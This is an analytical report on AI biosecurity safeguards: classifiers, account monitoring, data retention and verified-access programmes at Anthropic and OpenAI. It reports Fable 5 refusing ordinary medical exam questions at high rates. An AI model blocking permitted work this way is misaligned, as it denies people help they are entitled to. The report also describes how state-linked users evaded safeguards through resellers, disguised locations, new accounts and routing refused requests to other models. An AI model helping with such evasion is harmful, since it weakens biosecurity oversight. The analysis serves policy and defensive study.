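The announcement's most important omission is the miss rate before and after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't define "generally". Only the miss rate would show how much protection the company gave up, if any. Anthropic could publish that rate for a fixed set of test questions without releasing the questions themselves.

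### Fable 5 on medical questions

Before the August update, the independent study *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 6,845 questions from eight medical benchmarks. It counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
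| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | 0% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks. Fable 5 refused more often, and difficulty doesn't explain the gap. It failed to give a correct answer to 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models got 215 of those right. When Fable 5 did answer, it was correct 96.6% of the time.

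On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. The image version of MedXpertQA showed a similar pattern. A question about how a drug acts on a receptor resembles research biology more than a question about treating a patient does, so a classifier that responds to the topic would plausibly produce this pattern.

Okonkwo and colleagues also report that refusals on RareBench depended on the type of disease. The model refused 99.7% of cases in a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children and 48.8% in a small collection that included many adult autoimmune diseases. These rates match a second run, in which the team reworded the prompt for the 1,115 cases the model had refused, and it still refused 1,011. The paper presents the rates as results for the original prompt, but that can't be right,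 because the model refused all but seven of the 1,122 cases in that run. The type of disease therefore made almost no difference under the original prompt.

Okonkwo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the refusals and don't choose between them. Anthropic's biology classifier may have caused the refusals, which would mean it was blocking content far outside its stated scope and far more often than the company's average of under 5% of sessions would suggest. Alternatively, the cause may be a safeguard that Anthropic has not publicly described.

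The classifier is the more likely cause, and most of the refused content was probably within its scope. Okonkwo and colleagues compare the refusals with Anthropic's example about viral shells, but Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry. Ordinary medical questions could easily fall under a rule that broad. The session average is consistent with this, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

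Anthropic had described flagged requests as going to Opus 4.8, but all 1,945 refused responses in the study listed Fable 5 as the model. The API's default behaviour probably explains this mismatch, which seemed to count against a classifier having caused the refusals. A June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* already told developers to name a fallback model in their requests, and the paper's description of its methods doesn't mention doing so. Among the refused MedXpertQA text questions, 13% of the responses contained substantial reasoning before the block, which also fits a classifier that can stop an answer partway.

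Okonkwo and colleagues could probably have settled the matter with one more field from the API response. Anthropic explains in a developer guide that the API gives the same stop reason for a classifier block and a model refusal, but that a separate field names the classifier that acted. The team's list of what they recorded for each response doesn't include that field. A repeat of the study with the updated classifier should record it, and could also show whether the August update helped with medical questions as much as Anthropic claims.

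### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Some critics question the case for the blocks as well as the number of false positives. In a June guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic had not justified such broad blocks. The biologist considers all technology dual-use, so a company that wants special restrictions must show that its product is unusually dangerous. The biologist also argued that slow experiments limit progress in biology more than a shortage of intelligence does, so a model that reasons well would change less than Anthropic fears.

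The biologist also complains that outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's tests for biological risk. The post instead examines BioMysteryBench, a public biology benchmark from the company, and reports several errors. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes are from mice. The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. The post's argument about slow progress relies on two essays by Mechanize, which sponsors the newsletter and builds training environments for AI companies.

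Anthropic's August announcement addresses the main complaint, though it doesn't mention the post. The company says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also says sophisticated misusers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

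The argument about delay is fairly strong. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was mostly no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, and people in other fields got the better model sooner, except those whose unrelated work also triggered the classifier. But the argument only justifies a temporary block, so it gets weaker the longer the professional restrictions last.

Laboratory trials with novices have shown no significant overall gain, which supports the critics' view of the size of the danger. But those trials are weaker evidence about trained scientists and state programmes, both of which Anthropic cites as reasons for concern. The errors in BioMysteryBench don't resolve the dispute either, because a careless public benchmark is only indirect evidence about private tests.

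The secrecy complaint is harder to answer because Anthropic writes the biological-risk tests, interprets the results and decides whom to block. It has a good reason to keep detailed tests private, since publishing them could spread the knowledge they measure. Outside reviewers with access to the tests could check Anthropic's claims without making the material public.

Anthropic and its critics agree that it was worth unblocking questions about symptoms and coursework. They still disagree about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may need the same answer. Redrawing the boundary can't distinguish between them if their requests are identical.

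## Account history as a safeguard

A vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may send identical requests from different accounts. One account might belong to a university scientist who has asked about vaccines for two years, while the other might be three days old and share a network address with accounts the provider has banned. Providers use such facts from outside the current conversation, called account signals, to decide whom to investigate and ban.

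### What an account can reveal

| Signal | Why it may matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Past flags | The user may keep returning to a harmful goal | A virologist triggers false positives every week |
| Patterns across conversations | Harmless-looking answers can add up | Courses and research projects also build up over months |
| Identity and payment details | False details make a ban hard to enforce | A laboratory manager pays for colleagues abroad |
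| Region | The provider doesn't offer its service in some countries | The user is travelling or uses a privacy service |
| Links between accounts | One group may run many accounts | Thousands of strangers share a university network |

Of the account signals, only past flags and patterns across conversations have much to do with biology. The others mostly help verify users' identity and location.

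Providers can respond to a worrying account in several ways. Staff can review the account, which reduces the user's privacy but doesn't interrupt their service. A warning gives a careless user the chance to stop. Providers can also slow down or limit an account, send its biology questions to a weaker model, or suspend it. Suspension does the most damage if the provider is wrong, because the user also loses access for unrelated work, so it needs stronger evidence than a single refusal.

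### Safety identifiers

Many people use OpenAI's models without an OpenAI account, through another company's app that sends their questions under the company's own account. If a tutoring service has 50,000 biology students, suspending its account over one student would cut off the other 49,999.

Safety identifiers let OpenAI act against the one student. A safety identifier is a stable code for the end user, and OpenAI recommends that businesses attach it to each request. The business can make the code by hashing the student's email address, which always produces the same string of characters but doesn't display the address. OpenAI can then tell that Monday's and Thursday's questions came from the same student without learning the student's name. This works only if the business sends the same code every time, because codes don't carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's interfaces.

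If a user may be violating the rules, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs extra checks, and it withholds the answer if they fail. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated the rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models completely. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

The business can also lose access if its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. OpenAI first returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. OpenAI also expects businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the system depends on how well each business knows its own users.

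Large biology services could have trouble with the rule on repeated violations. If each of the 50,000 students asks ten questions a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the service produces 500 false flags a week. OpenAI's guidance doesn't specify how many flags count as repeated violations or whether the number depends on the customer's size. Identifiers should help, because they would show isolated flags spread over hundreds of students instead of one customer with 500.

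### Ten misusers among ten million accounts

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and ten of them belong to people who want help with a biological weapon. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags nine of the ten. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 other accounts. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a misuser is

9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%.

Suspending every flagged account would remove more than 1,100 innocent users for each misuser. Even reviewing the accounts, at 15 minutes each, would take about 2,500 hours.

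A second signal can narrow the list. Suppose it occurs in 50% of misusers' accounts and 0.5% of other accounts, so it is 100 times likelier for misusers. If it is independent of the detector, the two combine by multiplication:

odds after both = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂.

The odds are the number of misusers divided by the number of other users, and each *L* is how many times more likely a misuser is than another user to produce a given signal. The detector's *L*₁ is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900. Odds of one in a million become 0.000001 × 900 × 100 = 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

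| Accounts | Misusers | Others | Chance that an account belongs to a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Also showing an independent second signal | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Also showing a second signal common among biologists | 4.5 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

With the independent signal, reviewers could check the remaining accounts in about 14 hours. But an 8% chance that a user is a misuser is still far too low to justify automatic suspension, since 11 innocent users would lose their accounts for each misuser. Requiring the second signal also misses half of the misusers the detector had found. A third independent signal of the same strength would raise the chance to 90%, but on average only about two of the ten misusers would show all three.

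### Why signals overlap

The last row of the table is more realistic. The signals are independent only if innocent users flagged by the detector are no more likely to show the second signal than other innocent users. This is rarely true in biology, because many of the innocent people a biology detector flags will be biologists.

Suppose the second signal is a history of long conversations about viruses. It might occur in 0.5% of innocent accounts overall but in 20% of the innocent accounts that the detector flagged. About 2,000 innocent users would then remain on the list, and the chance that any one account on it belongs to a misuser would be about 0.2%. The second signal would therefore add hardly any information to the first.

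Someone who hides their location with a privacy service is more likely to use a private email service and an unusual payment method. A model provider that treats these signs of anonymity as three independent signals counts one privacy habit three times. It could measure the overlap by checking how often the signals occur together in accounts its reviewers have cleared.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

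Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which the company acted on evidence of this kind. The users were working scientists. Anthropic says that they got around its regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their research, but it does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | What the biology classifier did | What the account revealed |
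|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful | Blocked the requests | A military institute, and a platform serving countries where Anthropic offers no service |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the user to weaker models | A disguised location |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed the work | A reseller, with links to a banned network of accounts |
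| Venom compounds, mainly for new painkillers | Mostly allowed the work | A disguised location and state support |
| Redesign of toxins, mostly described as therapeutic | Mostly allowed the work | An unsupported region and a national research programme |

An account investigation can add to a classifier's protection, as the chikungunya case shows. In May 2026, the classifier blocked requests for help with the grant application. Anthropic still investigated because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. The requests came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Its developer had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

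Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic learned much more about the activity from the investigation, but the bans did not stop it for long.

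The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them went to older or smaller models, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical and says it gave limited uplift, though it also included planning and designing studies. Anthropic argues more convincingly that these models can't do expert-level biology, so a user confined to them gets less help.

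The poxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system can also help someone preserve or strengthen that ability. But a classifier strict enough to block the application would also block a lot of vaccine research.

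The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, since its purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its regional rules, so it didn't have to show that the research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken those rules, and Anthropic does not say what it would have done in that case.

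The cases can't show how accurate account monitoring is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian science. A link to such an institution can justify a closer look, but in this group it usually led to harmless work.

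### Why intent stayed unknown

Anthropic could read what the scientists had written but couldn't establish what the research was for. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company found no concrete attempt at outright nefarious use.

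Scientists may not know the full purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If someone in that position used a chatbot today, even a complete and honest conversation history would contain no sign of a harmful purpose.

Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. If skilled misusers disguise their work as ordinary research, an ordinary-looking conversation is weak evidence that a user is an honest scientist. It isn't evidence of guilt either, so a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as where the work will happen and who is paying for it.

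### How scientists responded

Two outside experts who reviewed the cases before publication found them alarming. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly seeking help from such models. Both went further than Anthropic, which did not conclude that any of the five projects belonged to a weapons programme.

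Other scientists were more sceptical. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* collects several of their comments, partly from the news pages of *Science*. The biologist Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. He would want to examine each researcher's publications, institution and funding, along with other evidence that the country had such a programme. Another objection was that companies can now decide which research is too dangerous and shut it down.

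Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said that in every example he had seen, scientists could have achieved the same result without AI. But he thinks AI puts such methods within reach of more people, and he sees a very real risk of entirely new ways to make viruses more harmful. His first point weakens the case that Claude gave these scientists much uplift, though it may have saved them a lot of time.

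Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against risky virus research for years, thinks the sceptics overlook the concealment. He argues that conscientious scientists doing basic research don't hide who they are. In *Anthropic Park*, he says that the chikungunya experiments could produce nothing useful and that the only reason to do them today is to threaten or cause harm. Anthropic doesn't go that far, and says that similar research could help develop vaccines.

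Concealment is weaker evidence than Wain-Hobson suggests. Anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they study bird flu or want help with a cover letter. Hiding it therefore shows that a user is willing to break Anthropic's rules, but very little about their reasons. The toxin researcher's request that Claude keep descriptions of the bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports is harder to explain this way. The researcher may have been hiding something dangerous, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential.

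### When an account isn't one person

Account history is useful only if the account belongs to one person who keeps using it. Someone who opens a new account has no history, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. Anthropic saw the same problem on a larger scale when it tried to stop Alibaba from copying Claude's abilities. After it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

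Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. The poxvirus reseller's account history mixed requests from more than a dozen customers, so a monitor could have combined harmless questions from different people into a pattern that none of them intended. It could also have missed a real pattern among tens of thousands of unrelated messages.

A stolen account still has its owner's history. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. If a thief used a hospital's key to ask about dangerous pathogens, the hospital's good record might delay detection, and the hospital could lose access over the thief's questions.

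Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic could trace the requests to Moonshot's network of accounts, but it could not use those accounts' histories to assess the individual customers.

Users can also spread their work over several providers, so that each company has only part of the history and none may have enough to recognise the whole project. Companies can share findings after an investigation, as Anthropic did in May. Sharing everyone's biology conversations before there was any suspicion would give each company more of the history, but it would severely harm users' privacy.

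### What providers may keep

Comparing a user's conversations over several weeks requires storing them. Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider checks prompts and answers and then discards them. A hospital may need such an agreement to protect patients, and a drug company may want one to protect unpublished research. The chikungunya platform also used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic could not see the content of its users' conversations.

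Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its version of these agreements, so it can count how often an account has triggered them. But it can't reread a discarded conversation to check whether a flag was a mistake. A virologist who was wrongly flagged 20 times could therefore have the same record as a misuser who was correctly flagged 20 times.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for these and similarly capable models, even for business customers that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the change on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and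 a log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Thirty days of history would cover a burst of activity on a new account but only a small part of a year-long project. A longer period would help find slow misuse, but it would also expose more private research to leaks or legal demands.

Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers objected to the policy even after Anthropic exempted its latest Opus model, and that OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August. Anthropic had warned that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

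Stored conversations raise concerns beyond their use in safeguards against automated misuse. In its threat report, Anthropic writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that could help others prepare for biological threats. The company presents this early view of dual-use research as an opportunity for policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Governments may well find such information valuable, but a scientist with unpublished results could reasonably be less willing to use a model whose provider regards users' research as a source of intelligence.

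### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system is meant to keep account history available for monitoring without Anthropic holding it. Conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer controls the encryption keys and access. Automated systems search a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They alert the customer if they find any, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

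An early version of Anthropic's zero data retention option became available in late November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep their data for 30 days. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which scans the data from time to time for 15 minutes. Anthropic receives an alert when the software finds a problem, but can't open the related conversations.

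According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the system is now in public beta for eligible organisations. It works on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft Foundry is planned. Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security staff can then investigate using the stored records. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

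The system makes most sense when someone other than the customer is misusing the model. If someone steals a drug company's credentials, the company is the right party to alert. Its staff may also recognise a flagged project as approved vaccine work much faster than Anthropic could. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the alert queue themselves. If misuse is as rare as in the ten-million-account example, most biology alerts will be false, and a bank's security team may have nobody who can judge them.

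Sending alerts to the customer makes much less sense when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A reseller that deliberately served users in unsupported countries would receive the alert about its own customers and could ignore it. Anthropic would know that the scan had found something, but it couldn't check the reseller's explanation against the conversations. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk if Anthropic checks them well. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give figures for how much misuse the scans catch or how many alerts are false.

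Metz reports that OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers and has begun early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. Such a system would make an investigation like the one into the chikungunya platform very difficult, unless automated checks inside the system could detect the pattern and report enough for OpenAI to investigate.

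### Mistaken suspensions and weak appeals

If a provider bans linked accounts and a link is wrong, an innocent user can lose an account because of someone else's behaviour. In one of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, the company linked nine accounts to a group that was developing military drones. Eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if they are controlled by the same people, who could otherwise move the weapons work to another account.

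False positives can build up on a biologist's account. If a provider suspended users after ten flags and its classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a virologist's questions, it would suspend the virologist after about 1,000 questions on average. Reviewing the conversations before each suspension would prevent this, provided the reviewer knows enough virology and the conversations still exist.

A more basic weakness of OpenAI's safety identifiers is that the company, by its own account, "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If it blocks a student on the tutoring service by mistake, the student stays blocked even if the service can show what went wrong. OpenAI requires high confidence before it blocks an identifier, which should make mistakes less common, but a permanent penalty is hard to justify if mistakes can't be corrected.

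Outside bodies don't necessarily check these decisions either. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five biology cases and that legal guardrails are missing. She worries about companies that might not act, but the lack of rules also affects users whom a company wrongly bans.

Providers have a reason not to explain suspensions fully, because a real misuser could learn which signals to avoid. They could still let a second reviewer examine the evidence in private and ask the user for information that the account doesn't contain. A virologist could supply a project description and the name of the biosafety officer who approved the work, and the reviewer could check both before deciding whether to restore the account.

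## Verified researchers and institutions

A virologist who appeals against a suspension may have to show who approved the work. In a trusted access programme, the provider asks for that kind of evidence before it relaxes restrictions.

### A claim typed into a prompt

A user's claim to be a vaccine researcher is very weak evidence that they are one, because someone planning harm can type it into a chatbot as easily as an honest scientist can.

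As with account signals, the value of the evidence depends on *L*, the probability that a misuser would produce it divided by the probability that an honest user would. The evidence is reassuring only if *L* is well below 1. Suppose 60% of honest people who ask about viruses mention a research job, and 90% of misusers do because they expect it to help. Then *L* is 1.5, and the claim makes misuse slightly more likely. If the provider confirms the job and the project with the employer, perhaps 50% of honest users would pass and only 1% of misusers. Then *L* is 0.02, and a pass cuts the odds of misuse to a fiftieth of what they were.

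Verifying a user probably reduces expected harm by less than it reduces *p*, the probability that a request is harmful. A verified virologist has a laboratory, trained colleagues and legal access to microbes, so they could do much more damage with a dangerous answer than a novice could. Verification can therefore raise *M*, the expected damage from a harmful request that the safeguard misses. If *p* falls fiftyfold and *M* rises tenfold, expected harm falls only fivefold. Experts also need less help, which reduces the model's own contribution, but it's hard to say by how much.

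A user's typed claim about who they are is still useful for harmless questions, because the model can adjust its explanation for a nurse or a schoolchild. But the claim shouldn't give the user access to anything that the provider would withhold from a stranger.

### What a provider can check

| Fact | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID and a selfie | Where the person works |
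| Organisation | Business records or an existing contract | Whether the applicant may act for it |
| Role | Confirmation from the employer | What the person does outside that role |
| Project | An approved protocol or grant | Whether a given question belongs to the project |
| Biosafety oversight | A committee's approval or a named officer | How carefully the committee examined the work |
| Security | Access reviews and rules on who may log in | Whether staff follow the rules |

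An identity check alone covers only the first row. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, the company accepts physical government documents but not student cards or employee badges. A passport is much harder to forge than a badge, but it doesn't name an employer. The check can therefore confirm a user's identity but not that she works on vaccines. An outside firm, Persona, holds the user's ID and selfie.

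Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic later revised its identity policy, but it doesn't apply to business customers, who are the most likely to apply for trusted access. For them, the provider has to verify an organisation as well as a person.

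None of the evidence in the table establishes intent. A biosafety officer can confirm that a vaccine project exists but can't know what every member of the team wants to do with the results, and people's intentions can change after approval. Verification makes misuse harder to hide and gives the provider somebody to hold responsible. These are large benefits, but they don't justify treating a verified user as harmless.

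### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its programme for biologists in partnership with the US government. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of its September models, approved life-science professionals can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards remain in place, so an approved protein designer who asks for help with a cyberattack will still be blocked.

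By September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The company said it was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad. By mid-November the programme also covered the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life-science researchers to apply and describes the current users as vetted organisations, but it does not say whether the US limit still applies.

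Approval lets researchers use more of a model they could already access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Scientists in most fields would therefore gain very little from approval.

Protein designers could gain a lot more. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1's designs for binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) to outside laboratories, and nearly 50% of the designs worked, across 12 targets. The company gives 10% to 15% as the usual rate. In another of Anthropic's binder tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Since the two models are nearly level without safeguards, much of an approved laboratory's gain on this task may come from removing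 them rather than from using the more powerful model.

Approved users are still monitored, either through Anthropic's 30-day retention of prompts and answers or through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had zero data retention could keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentioned no such exception for life scientists, so a drug company with confidential research had a harder choice than a security firm.

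### What cybersecurity tiers show

Anthropic's programme for security professionals shows how approvals of different breadth can work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, with which security teams can apply for the level of access that suits their work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the details:

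- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating incidents. Some individual researchers can qualify, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has authority to test. Individuals can't apply, and a review may take a few weeks.
- Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

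Anthropic tested the effect of the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the Defense Access settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the Red Team settings, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, so the other 16 failures must have come from the model's own limits.

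These challenges required attacks, so a tier for defenders should have blocked most of them. The tiers clearly gave users different capabilities. The test is small, and repeated attempts at one challenge aren't independent, but differences this large are hard to explain by chance.

Access tiers are harder to design for biology than for cybersecurity. A security tester can show that a computer system's owner has agreed to a test, so the approval applies to that system. Influenza has no owner who could agree to research on it, so a biology tier has to be defined by the type of work. This is difficult because the same laboratory method may serve both a vaccine project and a dangerous one.

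### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI's oldest access route for biologists dates from about the time of its 2025 ChatGPT agent model. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. The company considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the safeguards still block help associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. Institutions apply through their account representative, so the route doesn't help laboratories that don't have one.

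GPT-Rosalind is a separate series of OpenAI models for the life sciences. OpenAI opened it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States in April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and has offered it to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September. OpenAI judges applicants on whether their research has a clear public benefit, how well they govern it, and whether they restrict access to approved users in a secure setting.

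OpenAI introduced the first GPT-Rosalind as a purpose-built model, but GPT-Rosalind-6 shares its weights with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's programme therefore now resembles Anthropic's, in which vetting determines which questions the same underlying model will answer.

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested the first version of GPT-Rosalind by having it predict what unpublished RNA sequences do. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, based on 57 earlier scores. Using the best of ten overstates the model's advantage if the human scores came from single attempts, but the result still suggests why laboratories would want access.

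OpenAI's preview form, *Request access*, had more specific conditions. An institution needed a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It could give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and had to withdraw access promptly when the need ended. The applicant also had to pass a government ID check. Checking both the individual and the institution covers more of the facts in the table than either check would alone.

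The third programme covers OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission.

The contract allows only the activities described in the approved application, which can include vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching. These categories cover most legitimate biology, so how narrow an approval is depends mainly on how precisely the institution describes its work and how strictly OpenAI reads the description.

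The institution takes on several duties in return:

- It declares its reporting channels and controls against misuse by staff, such as regular reviews of who has access.
- It names someone to oversee the programme and respond to insider threats.
- It tells OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected misuse, unauthorised access or any breach of the terms.
- It reports material changes to the information in its application.
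- It compensates OpenAI for third-party claims that arise when someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. The duty to compensate OpenAI seems to apply even if a thief used the credentials, because the clause refers to "any use" of them in breach of the terms. This is a strong incentive to protect accounts, but a small institution might reasonably hesitate to accept open-ended liability for someone else's crime.

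### How the two companies differ

| | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Mainline models | Life-science series |
| Eligibility | Life-science professionals, with only US organisations using Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Organisations worldwide whose research has a clear public benefit |
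| Unit of approval | Mainly the organisation | The organisation and the uses it described | The organisation, which selects approved users |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps records for 30 days, or software scans the customer's records | The institution's named lead oversees use and reports problems | The institution controls and reviews access |

The companies have published different parts of their arrangements, so the table does not fully compare how strict they are. OpenAI describes the institution's duties at length, while Anthropic says more about its own monitoring. OpenAI also monitors approved users in its special access programme, and institutions that join Anthropic's programme will presumably have duties too.

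Anthropic can notice an odd pattern in the conversations but may not know whether it belongs to an approved experiment. A named lead at the institution can ask the researcher, but the lead has an incentive to protect colleagues and may know little about misuse. A good programme needs both Anthropic's monitoring and a named lead, with somebody outside the institution able to check what the lead reports.

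### Insiders and stolen credentials

Verification is weak against insiders, who misuse access they legitimately have. They pass the checks without lying because they work for the institution and their project may be real and approved.

Approval removes some of the warning signs that might expose a user who misuses access. A question about growing a virus can trigger a block or a review when it comes from the general public, but it is ordinary work at an approved virology laboratory. Monitoring has to detect departures from the approved project instead, such as a group with approval for enzyme research that starts asking about an unrelated virus. This requires the provider to have a specific description of the project, and even then a departure may be legitimate, because researchers often change direction for good reasons.

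The number of people under one approval matters as well. If each approved user has a probability *q* of misusing their access or losing their credentials in a given year, and the users are independent, the chance of at least one incident among *N* users is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With *q* at 0.1%, the chance is about 2% for a team of 20 and 39% for an institute that gives access to 500 people. This difference supports OpenAI's rule that institutions grant access only to people with an approved need, although a scientist who joins a project may have to wait for permission.

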